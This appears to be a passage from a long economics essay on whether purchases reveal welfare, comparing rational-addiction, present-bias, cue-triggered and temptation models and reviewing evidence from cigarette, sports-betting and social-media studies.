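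To get more definite answers, an evaluator has to leave some choices out. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those where other evidence shows that a person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see an empty road and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. On addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's system for predicting rewards when the user meets familiar cues, so the choices she makes away from those cues are a better guide to what she wants. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on neuroscience and on a judgement about which choices to discard.

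### What people say they would pay

Purchases are imperfect evidence of what people want, but so is what people say when asked. The amount they say they would pay can differ from what they pay when the money is real. Economists have measured this gap, which they call *hypothetical bias*.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) collected 83 comparisons of hypothetical and real amounts from 28 studies that measured both in the same way. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one. A few much larger gaps pull the average up. An earlier review of experiments, List and Gallet (2001), put the average overstatement at a factor of about three. So an answer of $13.50 might typically mean $10, but no single correction works for every product and every way of asking.

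People also overstate what they will do. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of the employees surveyed thought they were saving too little. A third of those said they planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none of them did. Perhaps they didn't really want to save more, or perhaps they did but never got round to it. The survey and payroll records are consistent with both explanations.

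Privacy is the best-known case of people stating a value that they don't seem to act on, which researchers call the *privacy paradox*. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. An offer of free pizza made students more willing to give real addresses, even if they had said they cared about privacy.

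Choices about privacy can be as unstable as survey answers, so it is too soon to infer from them that privacy is worth less than a slice of pizza. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers either a $10 gift card that they could use anonymously or a $12 card that linked purchases to their names, and then let them swap. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52% kept it, giving up $2 for privacy. Of those who started with the other card, only 10% paid $2 to become anonymous. The cards were assigned at random, so at least four in ten people must have had a price for privacy that depended on which card they held.

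The evidence on ethical goods is more mixed. Most consumers in surveys say they would pay extra for products with an ethical label. *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) tested this in 26 American grocery shops. Adding the label, which promises better terms for farmers, raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10% compared with a meaningless label. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. This suggests that some shoppers will pay extra for the label, as surveys report, while others, perhaps with less money to spare, prefer it only when it adds nothing to the price.

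Such gaps can also arise when people answer surveys sincerely. One shopper's choice of coffee makes almost no difference to farmers' incomes, and one person's refusal to share data does little to change how companies treat data in general. Someone can therefore want everybody to pay a little more, by law if necessary, and still see little point in paying more alone. Her survey answer is then about a rule for everyone, which she can't bring about by buying a different cup of coffee.

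Purchases and wages can be just as misleading about things people rarely buy directly. Economists estimate what people would pay for a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, object that these workers may have unusual preferences, that dangerous jobs differ from safer ones in ways other than risk, and that workers are bad at judging small changes in the risk of death. Their own survey asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, length of life and other features. This spares people from judging small risks, but the choices are hypothetical. Two people shown the same pair agreed only 61% of the time, partly because some answers were careless or uncertain and partly because tastes differ.

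### Combining purchases and reports

Purchases are good evidence of what people will buy under similar conditions, which is most of what the production sense of consumer sovereignty requires. They support the welfare sense only if we also assume that the buyer understood her options and would stand by her choice. What buyers say can cast doubt on that assumption, as when a regular customer says she wants to quit, but it is poor evidence of how much she would give up to quit.

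Beshears and colleagues suggest several ways to get closer to what people would choose on reflection. One is for an employer to require new staff to say yes or no to a savings plan, with no default. Participation then falls between the levels seen under automatic enrolment and under a default of not enrolling, but closer to the former, which suggests that many of those who never sign up would have joined if they had had to decide. Requiring a decision works well for a form that takes ten minutes, but it would do little for a smoker, who already makes an active choice every time she buys a pack.

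Researchers can also give more weight to the choices of people with experience or knowledge. That makes sense for credit card fees, where mistakes hurt quickly and people learn, and for headache pills, where pharmacists know something other shoppers don't. It makes less sense for cigarettes. Someone who has smoked for twenty years has plenty of experience and probably already knows about the health risks, but smoking may have strengthened the desire she is acting on. Averaging over many people doesn't help either if they are all biased in the same direction.

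A person's stated preference is more convincing when she gives something up for it, as a smoker does when she pays for a *commitment device*, a restriction on her own later choices. But she makes that choice when she isn't craving a cigarette. One could argue that being free of the craving lets her see her interests clearly, or that it makes her forget how much she enjoys smoking. Bernheim and Rangel discuss both positions and conclude that we can't tell which is right from her choices alone.

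## How economists model addiction

Economists cannot tell from choices alone whether a smoker is better off smoking, so they also need a theory of why she smokes. In all their models, smoking today can increase the desire to smoke tomorrow, an effect called *habit formation*. The models differ on whether she takes this effect into account when she buys a pack, and whether she then sticks to her decision.

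### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988) gave the account most favourable to consumer sovereignty in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. They argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the addict looks ahead and follows a consistent plan to maximise her satisfaction over her life.

In their model, a smoker's satisfaction at any moment depends on how much she smokes, what else she buys, and a stock built up from her past smoking. Each cigarette adds to the stock, and a fixed share of the stock fades each period. If S is the stock, c is the number of cigarettes she smokes in a period and δ is the share that fades, the stock changes by c − δS each period. If she smokes 200 cigarettes a month and a fifth of her stock fades each month, the stock settles at 1,000, where the 200 she adds equals the 200 that fades.

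A bigger stock of past smoking makes a smoker worse off, for example through poor health, but also makes her next cigarette more attractive. In the model, she knows both effects, so the full price of a cigarette to her is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do later. The model also covers good habits such as jogging, whose future benefits lower the full price.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. This property is *adjacent complementarity*. It requires more than a stock that makes the next cigarette attractive, because the harm from a growing stock also gives her a reason to cut back. In the simplest version of the model, she is potentially addicted if

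(σ + 2δ) · u_cS > −u_SS

Here u_cS measures how much extra stock adds to the appeal of another cigarette, −u_SS measures how quickly the damage from extra stock gets worse, and σ is the rate at which she discounts the future. People who are impatient or whose stock fades fast meet the condition more easily, because later damage counts for less in their decisions today.

Adjacent complementarity leads to the model's most distinctive prediction, that announcing a future price rise will reduce smoking today. Suppose a smoker is considering one more cigarette. It costs 50 cents and would give her 60 cents' worth of enjoyment. It would do 30 cents' worth of damage to her health, but make each cigarette she smokes next month 1 cent more enjoyable. If she plans to smoke 25 cigarettes next month, this one is worth 60 − 50 − 30 + 25 = 5 cents to her, so she smokes it. Then the government announces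 a cigarette tax starting next month, and she plans to smoke only 15. The cigarette is now worth −5 cents to her, so she skips it, although today's price hasn't changed. Someone who ignored the future would smoke it either way.

The model can also explain why light smokers are rare. When the habit is strong enough, there is a critical level of the stock of past smoking. Smoking dwindles to nothing below that level and climbs to a high level above it. A temporary shock can push a person over the critical level permanently. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War and is still addicted after the stress ends, although most addicted veterans did stop after returning home. When a person quits, smoking less today weakens the desire to smoke tomorrow. This process is faster for stronger addictions, so a rational person ends a strong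 addiction abruptly.

Critics objected that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because something bad has happened to them, such as a divorce, and that they would be "even more unhappy" without the drug. Becker and Murphy could also say that a smoker who wishes she could quit really wishes she had never built up the habit. That wish is consistent with smoking being her best option now that she has the habit.

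Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, reject this view but note that a defender might argue that hang-gliding, rock climbing and fast food are dangerous too, and we generally let people decide for themselves whether the risk is worth it. By this reasoning, if a taste for heroin is as legitimate as any other, a government has no reason to interfere except to inform people and to deal with harm to others.

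This defence depends on addicts weighing the future. Becker and Murphy's best evidence that they do is the response to the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. They cite an estimate that health information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% eleven years later. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the worst harm was decades away for them. This is strong evidence that smokers don't ignore the future altogether, but it doesn't show that they give it as much weight as they would want to.

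### Testing the model on cigarettes and milk

If the stock consists only of what a person consumed in the previous period, the model leads to a simple demand equation:

c_t = a + b · c_(t−1) + d · c_(t+1) − e · p_t

Consumption this year, c_t, depends on last year's consumption, with coefficient b, next year's consumption, with coefficient d, and this year's price, p_t. A positive b means that past smoking raises present smoking. A positive d means that people who will smoke more next year already smoke more now, as the theory predicts for people who plan. In the theory, d divided by b is the weight a person gives to next year relative to this year. If b is 0.4 and d is 0.36, for example, the person values a benefit next year at 90% of the same benefit now.

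The equation can mislead because something unrelated to planning, such as a fashion for cigarettes, may raise smoking several years in a row. Researchers therefore try to use only the part of past and future consumption that past and future prices explain. In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994) tested whether people smoke more when past and future prices are lower, and their results tended to support the theory. They also found that a lasting price change has almost twice as much effect in the long run as in the short run, which is consistent with habits changing slowly.

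Ten years later, Auld and Grootendorst applied the same method to other goods in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, with embarrassing results. Milk, eggs and oranges seemed to be rationally addictive, and milk was, by this measure, even more addictive than cigarettes.

If people drink 100 litres of milk in one year, 98 in the next and 96 in the year after, the middle figure is the average of the other two, so an equation that includes both neighbouring years fits perfectly. Any series that changes smoothly will tend to look like this, whether or not anyone is planning ahead. Auld and Grootendorst simulated data and found that false evidence of rational addiction was likely whenever consumption changed slowly from year to year, or when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that researchers will often be unable to use such data to distinguish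 rational addiction from simple persistence.

Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, tried to fix the test by replacing next year's consumption with next year's price in the equation. If people plan, a coming price rise should change what they buy now. The revised test correctly showed no planning among simulated consumers who never looked ahead. In the same annual Canadian data that had made milk appear addictive, a higher cigarette price next year was associated with less smoking this year, but next year's price had no statistically significant effect for milk, eggs or oranges.

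The new test is clearly better, but the estimated effect of next year's price on milk consumption was about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the loosest significance threshold Dragone and Raggi used. The data are national totals for a few decades, so there are few observations. I would not be confident from this evidence alone that Canadian smokers plan ahead and Canadian milk drinkers don't.

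The milk result shows that a positive weight on next year's consumption is poor evidence of rational addiction, which weakens much of the early support for the theory. Smokers may still plan ahead, because a test that gives the same result for milk and cigarettes is little evidence about either. Data on individuals avoid the smoothing that comes from adding up the consumption of millions of people. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990) used such data and found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than older and better educated ones. Becker and Murphy's model may therefore describe some smokers well and others badly.

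### Plans that fail in the moment

In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept the stock of past smoking in their model but dropped the assumption that people stick to their plans. They assumed that smokers have *present bias*, meaning that they put extra weight on immediate costs and benefits.

Suppose smoking gives a woman 10 units of enjoyment immediately and 12 units of harm the next day, and she multiplies all future payoffs by 0.7. When she plans the day before, both the enjoyment and the harm are in the future, so she weighs 7 against 8.4 and plans not to smoke. When the moment comes, the enjoyment counts for the full 10 but the harm still counts for only 8.4, so she smokes, even though she has learned nothing new. The 3.6 units of harm that she ignores (12 − 8.4) are her internality.

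Some smoking is still worthwhile in this model. If she got 13 units of enjoyment from a cigarette at a party, she would plan to smoke it and then do so. An extra charge of 3.6 would stop her from smoking the cigarette worth 10 but not the one worth 13, which is the basic argument for a corrective tax.

Whether she wants help depends on whether she foresees the problem. If she is sophisticated, she knows the day before that she will give in and lose 2 units overall. She weights that future loss by 0.7, so she would pay up to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units for a commitment device that stops her. If she is naive, she expects to keep to her plan, so she would pay nothing. A person who refuses such a device may therefore have no self-control problem, or may have one that she doesn't foresee.

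Present bias can also account for much of the evidence for rational addiction. If the woman learns from a health report that smoking will do her 15 units of harm tomorrow instead of 12, she counts that harm as 10.5 and doesn't smoke. She can also respond to announced price rises, because she still cares about the future, though not enough. Dragone and Raggi point out that the two models lead to equations of the same form, so consumption data can't sharply distinguish them. But the models have opposite implications for welfare. In Becker and Murphy's model, the cigarette she smokes is good for her on balance, while in Gruber and Kőszegi's she would be better off without it.

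The internality of 3.6 rests on a value judgement, because it treats the plan she made the day before as the right standard. One argument for that standard is that she would make the same plan a week or a month ahead, and disagrees with it only at the moment of smoking. But as with a commitment device, her choices alone can't show whether she judges better with the craving or without it.

### Cues that trigger mistakes

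A present-biased smoker does what she wants at the time. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose instead that addicts often use a drug by mistake, meaning that they act against their own preferences. In their model, past use makes addicts sensitive to cues, such as a bar where they used to smoke, which then trigger the mistakes. Addicts know this about themselves and try to manage it.

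The model draws on neuroscience about how the brain predicts pleasure. In experiments Bernheim and Rangel describe, monkeys received a signal a few seconds before a reward. At first their dopamine system responded to the reward. After enough repetitions it responded to the signal instead, and more strongly when the coming reward was larger. The response seems to forecast pleasure, and the brain normally corrects this forecast through experience.

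Addictive drugs interfere with that correction by acting directly on the dopamine system. The forecast then grows out of proportion to the pleasure that follows, and the person strongly craves something she may not enjoy very much. Other experiments support this separation of wanting from liking. Injecting amphetamine into part of a rat's brain made the rat want a reward more but not like it more. When researchers blocked dopamine in people who used amphetamine or nicotine, the users reported as much pleasure from the drug as before.

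Bernheim and Rangel's model of addiction has two modes. In the cold mode, a person chooses what she prefers, while in the hot mode she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. She can't choose her mode, but she can make the hot mode less likely by avoiding parties or by entering a clinic, which is a greater sacrifice.

In their simulation of a drug like cigarettes, the chance of unwanted use rises to as much as 25% a week. A heavily addicted smoker facing that risk would have a 68% chance of lapsing at least once in a four-week attempt to quit. Staying at home halves the weekly risk, which would lower the four-week chance to 41%. She can therefore fail repeatedly without ever changing her mind about quitting. This pattern is harder to explain with rational addiction, especially since many people relapse after the worst of the withdrawal is over, when they have already been through most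 of the difficulty of quitting.

But the simulated smoker also smokes on purpose for years, because the damage to her health comes slowly. She starts trying to abstain only when it begins to show. So even in this model, many of her purchases reflect what she wants. A clear weakness of the simulation is that price has almost no effect on smoking, which Bernheim and Rangel call probably unrealistic. Dragone and Raggi's estimates for Canada imply that a lasting 10% price rise eventually cuts smoking by about 6%.

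It is also unclear how far the model extends beyond drugs. Bernheim and Rangel note a debate about whether shopping, television viewing and internet use can be clinically addictive. These activities don't put a chemical into the brain, so the claim that they distort forecasts needs separate evidence. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* presents a more general model in which cues suddenly change how people take risks, treat others or weigh the present against the future. The paper also suggests that firms could use the model to design advertising.

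### The effort of resisting

*Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, models people as having preferences over sets of options as well as over the options themselves. In this model, a tempting option can make a set worse even if the person never chooses it. For example, a smoker who keeps a pack in a drawer and never opens it may still be worse off for having it there.

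Each option x has an ordinary value u(x) and a temptation value v(x). The value of a set of options is the highest u + v available in it, minus the highest v in it. Suppose not smoking has an ordinary value of 5 and a temptation value of 0, and smoking has an ordinary value of 3 and a temptation value of 1. With no cigarettes in the house, the woman gets 5. With a pack in the drawer, u + v is 5 for not smoking and 3 + 1 = 4 for smoking, so she still doesn't smoke, but resisting the temptation reduces the value she gets to 5 − 1 = 4.

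If the temptation value of smoking rises to 4, smoking scores 7 and she gives in. Subtracting 4 leaves her with 3, the same as if smoking had been her only option. She would give up to 2 units to keep cigarettes out of the house.

A present-biased woman who is sure she will resist cigarettes has no reason to pay for a limit, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a woman who never smokes would still pay to be rid of the pack because resisting it is unpleasant. Her discomfort doesn't appear in sales records, where she looks the same as someone with no interest in cigarettes. Economists could in principle detect it by observing what she pays to remove the option. The theory therefore keeps the idea that choices reveal preferences, but applies it to choices about which options to have available.

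In *Harmful Addiction* (2007), Gul and Pesendorfer applied the theory to drugs and found that taxes reduce users' welfare while a ban may increase it. A tax makes giving in more expensive but leaves the temptation in place. The conclusion depends heavily on their account of temptation and on a ban making the drug hard to get.

### What separates the models

| Model | Do purchases reflect welfare? | Do people want limits on themselves? | Which policy follows? |
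|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Yes, given what the buyer knows and the habit she already has | No, because a limit can only remove useful options | Inform buyers and deal with harm to others |
| Present bias | Not always, because buyers give later costs too little weight | Yes if they foresee the bias, no if they are naive | Tax the good to make up for the cost that buyers ignore |
| Cue-triggered mistakes | Yes in the cold mode, not reliably in the hot mode | Yes, to avoid cues or block later use | Reduce cues, support treatment and make voluntary limits easier; taxes can backfire |
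| Temptation | Only in part, because purchases leave out the effort of resisting | Yes, even if they expect to resist | Help people remove the option; a ban may do better than a tax |

Addicts' demand for limits on their own choices distinguishes these models better than their response to prices does. Bernheim and Rangel describe alcoholics who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, and addicts who check into locked clinics because they expect cravings and don't want to be able to act on them. Becker and Murphy's addict would do neither, since she already expects to follow her plan. These cases are good evidence that Becker and Murphy's model doesn't fit everyone, but weaker evidence about the typical smoker, because people who enter a locked clinic are likely to have unusually severe problems and be unusually aware of them.

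## What the evidence shows on cigarettes, gambling and social media

People who check into locked clinics are unusual, but researchers have also offered limits to ordinary smokers and phone users and counted how many accepted. If users of a habit-forming product want to use less, accept binding limits, and are better off when their use falls, it is hard to argue that their purchases show what is good for them. The evidence on these three points is most complete for social media and thinnest for gambling.

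### Cigarettes

Most American smokers say they want to quit. In the Philippines, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested whether smokers would back such a wish with money. Staff from a bank in Mindanao approached 2,000 smokers in the street, so the sample was not limited to people already looking for help. Roughly seven in ten wanted to stop at some point, but fewer than one in five wanted to stop now. About half expected to quit within six months. A year later, only 9% to 15% of the comparison group had stopped, depending on how one counts people who took no test. Many of these smokers therefore probably underestimated how hard quitting would be.

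The bank offered a savings account to 781 randomly chosen smokers. Those who accepted deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add more but not withdraw anything. After six months, they were due to take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money, without interest, to those who passed and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test.

Only 83 people, or 11%, signed. Most opened the account with the minimum, but the average balance grew to about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. Two-thirds of those who signed failed to quit and lost their deposits. Another group of smokers was offered cards with pictures such as a blackened lung, which required no commitment. More than 99% accepted a card, but the cards had no detectable effect on quitting.

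The savings offer seemed to help smokers quit. The bank tested people again after a year, at short notice and with no deposits at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, an increase of more than a third.

The contract itself can't explain all of this. In the largest wave of the trial, 11.5% of those offered the contract passed the test, compared with 8.5% of the comparison group, counting everyone who took no test as a smoker. But only 49 of the 515 people offered the contract signed it, and nine of them passed. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they account for only 1.7 of the 3 points. The rest is due either to chance or to people who turned down the contract but quit anyway. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible.

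In *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2005), Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan used American and Canadian surveys to compare people who were likely to smoke with people who were not. They found that higher cigarette taxes made the likely smokers happier relative to the others. A tax should make Becker and Murphy's rational smoker worse off but can help a present-biased one, so the finding favours present bias. The study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because something else that affected likely smokers may have changed along with taxes. The average gain could also hide losses among people who keep smoking and pay more.

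### Sports betting

In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sports betting, and states then legalised online betting at different times. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) followed the bank and card transactions of about 230,000 households through 26 of these legalisations. It compared changes in states that had legalised online betting with those in states that had not.

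Households that bet deposited an average of $180 a quarter with betting sites, and about two-thirds of them made more than one deposit. They did not cut back on lottery tickets or online poker, and they spent more on restaurants and cable television. The money came out of savings, as legalisation reduced households' net investment in shares and funds by about 14%, and each dollar of betting reduced it by just under a dollar. Among households with little financial slack, credit card balances rose by about $368 relative to other households, and overdrafts became more frequent.

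The dollar-for-dollar estimate relies on men doing roughly three-quarters of sports betting. It is valid only if legalisation changed men's investing relative to women's through betting alone, which is plausible but hard to check. Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio used credit-bureau data instead, and also found that legalisation damaged people's credit, especially in lower-income households. The Regulatory Review's *The Consequences of America's Big Bet on Sports Gambling* points out that their study covers all adults in the sample, not just gamblers. The average harm to a bettor is therefore presumably much larger than the average they report.

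Lower savings don't prove that betting is a mistake, since someone who takes up skiing also saves less. David Forman of the American Gaming Association, an industry body, argued in 2024 that customers see betting as entertainment, not as an investment (quoted in a presentation of *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, Brown, Grasley and Guido 2025). On this view, a bettor's losses are what he pays for his fun, but the argument works only if he knows how much betting costs him.

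In an experiment, Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025) found that the average participant expected to break even but lost 7.5 cents of every dollar he bet. At that rate, someone who bets $200 a week would lose $780 a year on a hobby he thought was free. He might still think it was worth $780 if he knew the cost, but he has never made that decision. According to Stanford IFDM's *Sports betting's rise and line between entertainment and problem gambling*, the mistake was largest among people who bet on parlays, which combine several bets into one that pays only if all of them win.

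Some bettors also wanted to bet less and struggled to do so, though self-control problems mattered less than overoptimism. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2026) note in a later brief that all 444 participants bet a lot, so casual bettors may be different. An overoptimistic bettor is easy to mistake for a satisfied customer. He doesn't know that he is losing, so he doesn't want to cut down and sees no reason to accept a limit.

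There is less evidence on limits for gamblers. The trade outlet InGame describes an Australian study in which Kristle Romero Cortés and colleagues found little sign that most light-touch tools, unlike those that restricted betting directly, changed how people bet. They also found that annual tax refunds did not lead more people to start betting, but raised the average bets of customers whom the platforms' algorithms had already identified as at risk.

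The 2026 version of *Gambling Away Stability*, by Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, reports that the harm falls mainly on frequent bettors and households with low savings. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that Britain's gambling industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of people who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. If spending is a vote on what firms should make, the people with the least control over their gambling may have most of the votes.

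### Paying people to use their phones less

Courts have considered whether social media is addictive, even though it contains no nicotine and users can't gamble away their savings on it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms. The most detailed evidence on this question comes from a 2020 experiment.

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day. In the first survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount and almost nobody said too little. More than half said they used them too much, and on average they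 wanted to cut back by about a third.

A random quarter of the participants learned that they would earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps. The payments would start three weeks later and last for three weeks. During that time, these people used the apps 56 minutes less per day than the others, a fall of 39%. As habit formation predicts, their daily use was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that.

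Announcing the payments in advance also tested Becker and Murphy's prediction that people respond to a price change before it happens. If they were right, participants would have cut down in the three weeks before the payments, most of all near the end. Participants did cut their use by about 5 minutes a day, but mostly in the first days after the announcement. Their response in the later days was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully account for their habits.

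But the participants understood their habits. When the economists asked them to predict their future use, they correctly expected it to stay lower after the payments ended. They knew that using the apps less now would make it easier to use them less later, but they hardly acted on this knowledge.

### Limits and the 31 percent estimate

The economists also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it immediately, some had to wait up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Nobody earned anything by setting a limit, but 89% set one that was tight enough to affect them, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went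 to other apps on the phone.

The average participant gave up $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, so people with no severe problem will also pay to limit themselves. Far more of them accepted limits than in the Philippine trial, but a phone limit is easier to accept than a savings contract. Breaking it costs no money, and participants could opt out permanently, as about 4% did.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, about twice the reduction that the limits produced. The difference comes from their model. In the model, a person planning ahead correctly judges what an hour on the apps is worth to her, but when the time comes, temptation makes her act as if it were worth γ dollars more.

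The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day, so it would take about $2.68 to reduce it by a full hour. The limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If they removed all of the temptation and did nothing else, then

γ = 2.68 × 24.3/60 ≈ $1.09 an hour

A charge of $1.09 an hour would therefore bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

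Habit formation makes the long-run effect larger. Judging by how the effect of the payments faded, an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next and 0.10 in the one after that. All the later effects together come to about 0.49 minutes. Removing temptation for good would thus reduce use directly by 24.3 minutes, and the weaker habit would reduce it further:

24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

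That is 31% of the 153 minutes people spent on the apps.

The habit calculation is the least certain part of the estimate. It implies that the limits should have become more effective as people's habits weakened, but their effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. People may have become less motivated to keep to the limits, which would hide the effect of weaker habits. It seems safest to treat 16% as the observed effect of limits and 31% as a reasonable estimate of what would happen if temptation disappeared permanently. Both figures could be too low as estimates of self-control problems, because many participants could extend their limits when tempted.

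The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits. Before the experiment, only 5% used an app to limit their phone use, so just offering such tools would probably have a smaller effect. Short videos and the algorithms that select them have become more important since 2020, so the share may differ today.

People also vary widely around the average. A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%.

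### Whether people feel better with less

Both the payment group and the limit group reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of their phones. The payments raised an overall measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The limits raised it by 0.04, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement was in concentration, with no clear change in happiness, anxiety or depression. The paid group could earn up to $150, which may also have improved their mood a little.

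Trials in which people gave up a platform entirely had similar results. In one published in 2020, Allcott and colleagues report that four weeks without Facebook raised wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In another, published in 2025, an additional five weeks without Facebook or Instagram raised a related measure by about 0.05.

These gains are small, but any gain is surprising. Most users want to be paid before they will give up a platform, so by revealed preference, going without it should make them worse off. One explanation is that they overestimate how much they will miss it. Another is that a wellbeing survey leaves out things they value, such as keeping up with the news. Or the platform may be valuable to each user mainly because everyone else is on it.

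### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested the last explanation with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked TikTok or Instagram users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would draw a random payment for one student at each university, who would receive it only if it was more than the amount he had named. Students therefore had no reason to exaggerate.

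Next, the students considered the case where the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to leave too. Finally, they said whether they would want all these accounts, including their own, switched off for four weeks, and what they would pay or need to be paid for that. The others would receive just enough money to compensate them for leaving, so a student had little reason to choose on their behalf. Students who didn't use the platform answered only this last question.

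| Average amount for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user needs, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| A user needs, to leave when others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| A user would pay, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| A non-user would pay, for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |

The average TikTok user is $24 worse off than he would be if nobody on campus used it. If he alone quit, he would lose another $55, so he stays even though he would rather the platform did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. A rational person with no self-control problem can be caught in it, because using the platform is his best response to everyone else's use. The externality is the loss that other people's use imposes on anyone who stays away, which for the average user is $79 ($24 plus $55). This is a more basic problem for the welfare sense of consumer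 sovereignty than present bias, because a person can choose correctly for himself and still be worse off than if the product did not exist.

An agreement to leave together would be hard to keep. Even after the researchers had asked other students to leave, the average TikTok user would still want to be paid $39 to stay away, so he would be tempted to go back. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) argue that a platform's earliest users usually benefit from it, since they join when there is little to miss. As the platform grows, more of its new users join because staying away has become unpleasant.

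The students' explanations fit this account. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they still used it for fear of missing out. Fewer cited addiction (11% on Instagram and 33% on TikTok). The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which do little to exclude people who don't use them. The average user wanted to be paid to give up map apps even if everyone else gave them up too, so a general dislike of technology can't explain the results for TikTok and Instagram.

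The experiment has several weaknesses. The students were considering a mass deactivation that never happened. It would have required two-thirds of the students at a university to take part, but the recruiting company's panel included about 7% of undergraduates at the sampled universities. Participants in the Instagram experiment thought there was a 45% chance of reaching the target, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions came close to deception. Students who doubted the deactivation would happen may have answered carelessly, though those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly.

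Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused seem to have liked the platform more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those in the final sample. The students were also valuing a four-week break during the summer holidays, which someone could enjoy without wanting the platform to disappear for good.

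The results for Instagram are weaker than the average suggests. The median Instagram user would want to be paid $10 if everyone left the platform, and only 46% would be better off if everyone did. The median TikTok user would pay $10 for everyone to leave, and 60% would be better off. But when asked directly which world they preferred, only 33% of TikTok users chose one without TikTok, a smaller share than for Instagram. Since the order of the two platforms depends on the question, the exact shares deserve little confidence. There is better evidence that people value a platform much more when they imagine leaving by themselves than when they imagine everyone leaving.

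### Why heavy use may still be worthwhile

The same studies also make a good case for trusting users. Even if the 31% estimate is right, more than two-thirds of the time people spend on these apps is not due to self-control problems. In the first survey, 34% of participants were not interested in time limits at all, and most said their phones made their lives better. Nearly nine in ten of the Filipino smokers turned down the savings contract. Some of these people were probably naive, but surely not all.

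Overuse may also do little damage, because people were often nearly willing to spend the time they regret. In the model of Allcott and colleagues, temptation is worth $1.09 an hour, so the worst of the extra minutes cost a person $1.09 an hour and the average one costs about half that. For 24.3 extra minutes a day, the loss is 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Across 254 million American users, Allcott and colleagues put the loss at about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. By these estimates, people use social media too much but are still much better off with it.

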